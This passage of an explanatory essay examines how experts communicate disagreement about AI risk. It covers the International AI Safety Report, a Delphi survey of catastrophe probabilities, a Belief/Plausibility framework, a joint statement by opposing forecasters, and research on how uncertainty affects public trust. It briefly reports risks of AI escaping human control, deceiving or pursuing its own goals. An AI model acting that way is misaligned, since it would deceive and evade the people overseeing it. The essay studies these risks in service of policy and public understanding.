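| Full distribution | Each member's answer | A chart running from 0% to 60%, with a median of 5% | The reasons for the answers |
| Majority report with signed dissents | The majority's case and the dissenters' | Eight members at 10% or less, two named members at 50% or more, and the reasons on both sides | Differences within the majority, and the views of anyone afraid to sign |
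| Joint statement by opponents | What two opponents agree on and what they still dispute | The members at 1% and 60% both want testing but disagree about how fast AI will improve | How many people hold each view |

Signed dissents are best known from courts. The other three formats have prominent recent examples in AI.

### One text from a hundred experts

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a consensus statement on AI. It grew out of the 2023 summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park in England, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. More than 30 people wrote it, and over 100 experts contributed. Outside specialists, companies, campaign groups and advisers nominated by governments commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say.

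The text marks disagreement in its wording, usually without names or numbers. It says that some economists expect new work to replace what AI automates, while others expect employment and wages to fall significantly. It also says it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in hacking. For progress up to 2030, it presents four scenarios ranging from stagnation to acceleration. The introduction acknowledges that contributors "differ on some points", and a disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any other contributor or any government.

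A reader therefore learns that experts disagree about jobs, but not who disagrees or whether they split evenly or nineteen to one. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects its effects to be gradual, were both senior advisers. The summary states that current systems can't yet permanently escape human control but are getting better at relevant skills. Hinton and Narayanan might each have written that sentence differently. An advantage of the format is that people with cautious employers can contribute without putting their names to any particular claim.

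Twenty-nine countries, including Britain, China, France, Germany, India, Japan and Saudi Arabia, each nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition, as did the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Nominating an adviser doesn't commit a government to the findings, so news stories and commentators have overstated governments' role by describing the edition as backed by 30 countries. Britain and India did go a little further than nominating advisers. A minister from each wrote a foreword, and Britain's AI Security Institute helped run the project.

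The United States did not nominate anyone. Equitable Futures' commentary *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026) calls this a refusal, and Bengio confirmed that the US government had declined to back the report after supporting the first edition. The government's decision is not evidence that American experts rejected the findings. Several of the report's writers work at Stanford, Harvard or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

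### What 272 experts answered

The *Delphi method* produces a group judgement without a meeting. Experts answer a questionnaire privately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and can then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used three rounds of this method with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025.

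The questionnaire covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something the researchers considered comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. Experts did this once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.

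On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm without added safeguards. With pragmatic safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The table lists four of the most severe risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
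| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These appear to be the experts behind the 10% figure that NDTV reported. The panel put each of 18 separate risks at 10% or more, but the researchers didn't ask for an estimate of the total danger. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they were all different descriptions of the same few disasters, it could be as low as the largest single estimate, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated and warn readers not to infer an overall figure.

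The published averages also don't show how much the experts disagreed. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% shows only how precisely the study measured the average, but a reader could easily take it for the range of expert opinion. Saeri and colleagues write that experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophic outcomes are. An average of 20% could mean that everybody said 20%, or that a fifth of the panel was certain of disaster and the rest ruled it out. The main charts don't distinguish these cases, because they average the experts' answers too. A few high answers also pull up an average, as in the ten-person panel above, where the median is 5% but the mean is 14.4%.

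The panel agreed more about who should act. For most risks, it gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and it considered users and the public most vulnerable. Only nine participants reported working for a frontier AI company, so developers had little part in these judgements.

### How much agreement the method creates

Experts in a Delphi study may converge because they learn from one another, or because they don't like being in the minority. Lorenz (2011) gives both as reasons why people revise an estimate after seeing other people's.

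Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that answers in early Delphi studies usually converged strongly, mostly between the first and second rounds, and that groups became more accurate on questions whose answers the researchers could check. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites a later review in which Delphi groups outperformed groups that did not exchange views. But people also converge on wrong answers. When an experimenter asked people with mathematical training to estimate the areas of irregular shapes, and gave them a false figure for the group's estimate, most tended to move towards it.

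The most detailed evidence on real experts comes from mental health. *Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020) analysed five studies in which professionals decided which of 160 to 184 aspects of patients' functioning mattered in treating schizophrenia. Before the final round, participants saw what percentage of their colleagues had called each item relevant. They then changed only 11.2% of their ratings. Support usually rose for items that at least 75% had called relevant and fell for the rest.

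This looks like the effect of a strong majority, but everyone received the feedback, so there is no comparison group. The researchers had also asked participants to keep the final list as short as possible. Items with 60% support may have lost votes because participants looking for something to cut would start with those.

It is hard to say how much convergence to expect in the AI study. The researchers filled in each expert's earlier answers in advance, which made it easy to keep them. They also shared written reasons as well as charts, and Barrios and colleagues cite an experiment in which reasons changed fewer minds than statistics did. But the charts showed everyone where the majority stood, and participants also received AI-generated summaries of the comments, whose emphasis could have influenced them. The results section gives no figures for how far answers moved between rounds, though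 these could be calculated from the public data.

Agreement can also rise because dissenters leave. Of the 272 AI experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned* (Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini, 2026), an editorial on Delphi studies in critical care medicine, warns that people who drop out may be more inclined to disagree than those who stay. In *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, two participants who disagreed with a statement skipped a round, which made agreement look higher than it was. In the worst case, if 70 people on a panel of 100 agree and the 21 who leave are all dissenters, agreement rises from 70% to 89% (70 of 79) although nobody has changed their mind.

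The method tends to push people toward agreement, so any disagreement that remains is probably real. The AI experts still differed widely on the chance of catastrophe after three rounds, so an honest summary has to include that. Their agreement about who is responsible is weaker evidence of what they thought before seeing one another's answers. Nasa and colleagues think researchers should report lasting disagreement as rigorously as consensus, because such disagreement shows where more research is needed.

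### Asking how much the experts know

A distribution of probabilities doesn't show whether experts disagree about the evidence or about how much evidence there is. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a replacement for a single probability that would separate the two. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, published the brief in May.

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence for rolling a star, which Lohn calls *Belief*, is 1/6. At most four sides could have stars, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two values represents your ignorance about the hidden sides. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

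An expert on AI risk could likewise divide their judgement into evidence for a catastrophe (*C*), evidence against one (*N*) and ignorance (*I*), which add up to 1. Then

Belief = *C*, Plausibility = 1 − *N*, and probability = *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*).

Two researchers might both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. One thinks the evidence is complete, with *C* = 0.1 and *N* = 0.9. The other thinks nine-tenths of what matters is unknown, with *C* = 0.01 and *N* = 0.09. A survey would record the same answer for both, but the Plausibility of catastrophe is 10% for the first and 91% for the second. A government might reasonably respond to the first researcher by deciding whether a 10% risk is acceptable, and to the second by paying for more research.

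Groups can also give very different risk estimates while seeing the same amount of evidence for catastrophe. Lohn discusses an earlier study in which sceptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%. Both figures are compatible with the same tiny amount of evidence for it (*C* = 0.0005) if the sceptics see strong evidence against and the worried group sees almost none. In that case, the two groups would disagree about the evidence against catastrophe.

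Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These are sensible questions, and an expert could answer them in words.

The arithmetic is harder to recommend for public use. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If both are simply unsure about the rest, combining their judgements gives a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. If both instead assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, Belief falls to about 3% or 4%, depending on which rule the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts have had less practice with these quantities than with probabilities. The headline "AI catastrophe 91% plausible" would be accurate for the second researcher above but would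 mislead nearly all readers.

### Opponents who write together

In April 2025 two teams published well-known and very different forecasts. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes AI that automates AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That July, members of both teams attended a two-day CSET workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

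The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which both sides revised until they accepted it. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points of agreement. Both sides agree that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human values, and that current systems should not control anything critical, such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They also agree that developers should publish their safety measures and admit independent auditors, and that governments should watch for any company whose AI is rapidly improving itself in secret.

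The statement is just as clear about what they dispute. Kokotajlo's team thinks AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best humans will more likely than not arrive within a decade. As of late 2025, the median forecasts of its three members were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They disagree because Kokotajlo's team thinks automated research would speed up everything else, while Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would still have to learn from slow experience in the real world.

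Kapoor also helped write the International AI Safety Report, but its readers wouldn't learn any of this from his name on the contributor list. The joint statement shows which facts would settle the argument. Its policy proposals are also more credible because the two camps are very unlikely to have reached them through shared alarm or shared complacency.

However, it doesn't show how many researchers hold each view. It leaves out researchers who think both teams are wrong, and someone who knew only this debate might assume the profession was evenly split. Some of the agreement is also weaker than it appears. Both sides accept that AI is a normal technology for now, but one expects that to remain true for a few years and the other for decades.

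People on opposite sides of a debate can also make the same mistake. All five forecasters expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast already looks too cautious, given AI's mathematical breakthroughs in 2026.

### Should an expert body aim for agreement?

The arguments for a single message are mostly practical. Visible dissent can weaken public support for a policy even when dissenters are few, and the policy's opponents can quote the dissent without mentioning the majority. A single agreed text also makes it harder for a minister to pick the expert who says what the minister wants to hear.

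The philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore argue in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that demanding near-unanimity damages the deliberation that makes a conclusion trustworthy. If a body loses its authority whenever somebody disagrees, its members have a reason to hide their doubts, and a stubborn minority can block any conclusion. Beatty and Moore prefer *deliberative acceptance*, in which members let a position stand as the group's view because they think the discussion was good, and the group honestly reports how many still disagree.

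Dissent can strengthen the majority view in this way only if the dissenter is willing to vouch for the process. A dissenter who writes "I think my colleagues are wrong, but they heard me out" tells outsiders something that the majority can't credibly say about itself. The lone dissenter similarly shows that the other nine were free to disagree. But a researcher who resigns and accuses the company of recklessness doesn't increase confidence in the colleagues who stay.

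The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments every few years. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. For example, the IPCC's 2007 assessment projected that sea levels would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of the great ice sheets, because scientists couldn't yet model it well. Policymakers who remembered only the range would have missed the outcome with the worst consequences.

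Bommasani (2025) points out in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. An expert body that published only what everyone accepted would therefore say a lot about fraud and very little about extinction, which readers could mistake for reassurance.

Bommasani still wants more consensus. He argues that the AI field has many ways of producing evidence and one good way of summarising it, the International AI Safety Report, but no way of getting scientists to work through their disagreements. NeurIPS, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, could at little expense try a standing working group, a category for papers that seek agreement on policy questions, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. The surveys would be especially useful because comparing researchers' views before and after would show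 how much of any agreement came from the discussion.

The proposal borrows from the IPCC, whose authors reach agreement by discussion rather than voting. When they can't agree, they can use standard phrases tied to numerical likelihoods, set out rival interpretations and attach dissenting comments. Governments review the summary for policymakers line by line, but scientists can veto changes that misstate the science. The process combines a consensus statement with something like signed dissents, though Oppenheimer and colleagues' complaint shows that disagreement may still not reach the headline.

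Bommasani answers critics who say AI researchers are too divided by arguing that climate scientists were once divided too, and that people with opposed views can agree on how to measure things. The topics suggested for the conference are deliberately narrow, such as which tests of AI models are reliable enough for regulators to use, and whether laws should single out models by the computing power used to train them. Agreement on those looks achievable and would help legislators, but the public wouldn't learn from it how dangerous AI is. The conference also depends heavily on industry money, a conflict of interest Bommasani thinks it can manage much as it does in peer review. But many Americans already doubt the honesty of AI scientists and may want more assurance.

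### What openness costs

Experts sometimes hide uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website and a preregistered replication with a national sample. Participants read a figure on a subject such as immigration or global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal warning that it was uncertain.

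People noticed the uncertainty in both forms. Their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. If this holds for AI, giving the range of researchers' estimates should reduce trust less than saying that researchers are unsure. But the ranges in these experiments reflected the limits of a measurement, not disagreement among researchers, which audiences tend to react to more negatively.

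Openness about bad news may have greater drawbacks. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) report preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 people in representative samples from the United States and Denmark. The experiments compared vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine with messages that openly described either its good or its bad features.

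People who read about the vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to accept it, but they trusted the health authorities more than people who read the vague message did. The vague message didn't increase acceptance, and it led to more belief in conspiracy theories. The authorities could therefore gain trust by being frank, but fewer people would get vaccinated in the short term.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on AI, showing people the same expert disagreement in different formats and asking how much they trust the experts. The vaccine result is probably the better guide for a company deciding whether to publish a worrying test result, since both cases involve an organisation admitting faults in something it wants people to use. The cases differ, though, in whether a refusal does harm. Health officials had good reason to regard a refused vaccine as a loss, but if a frank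 safety report persuades a hospital not to let an unreliable AI agent handle its prescriptions, the patients may be better off even though the company loses a customer.
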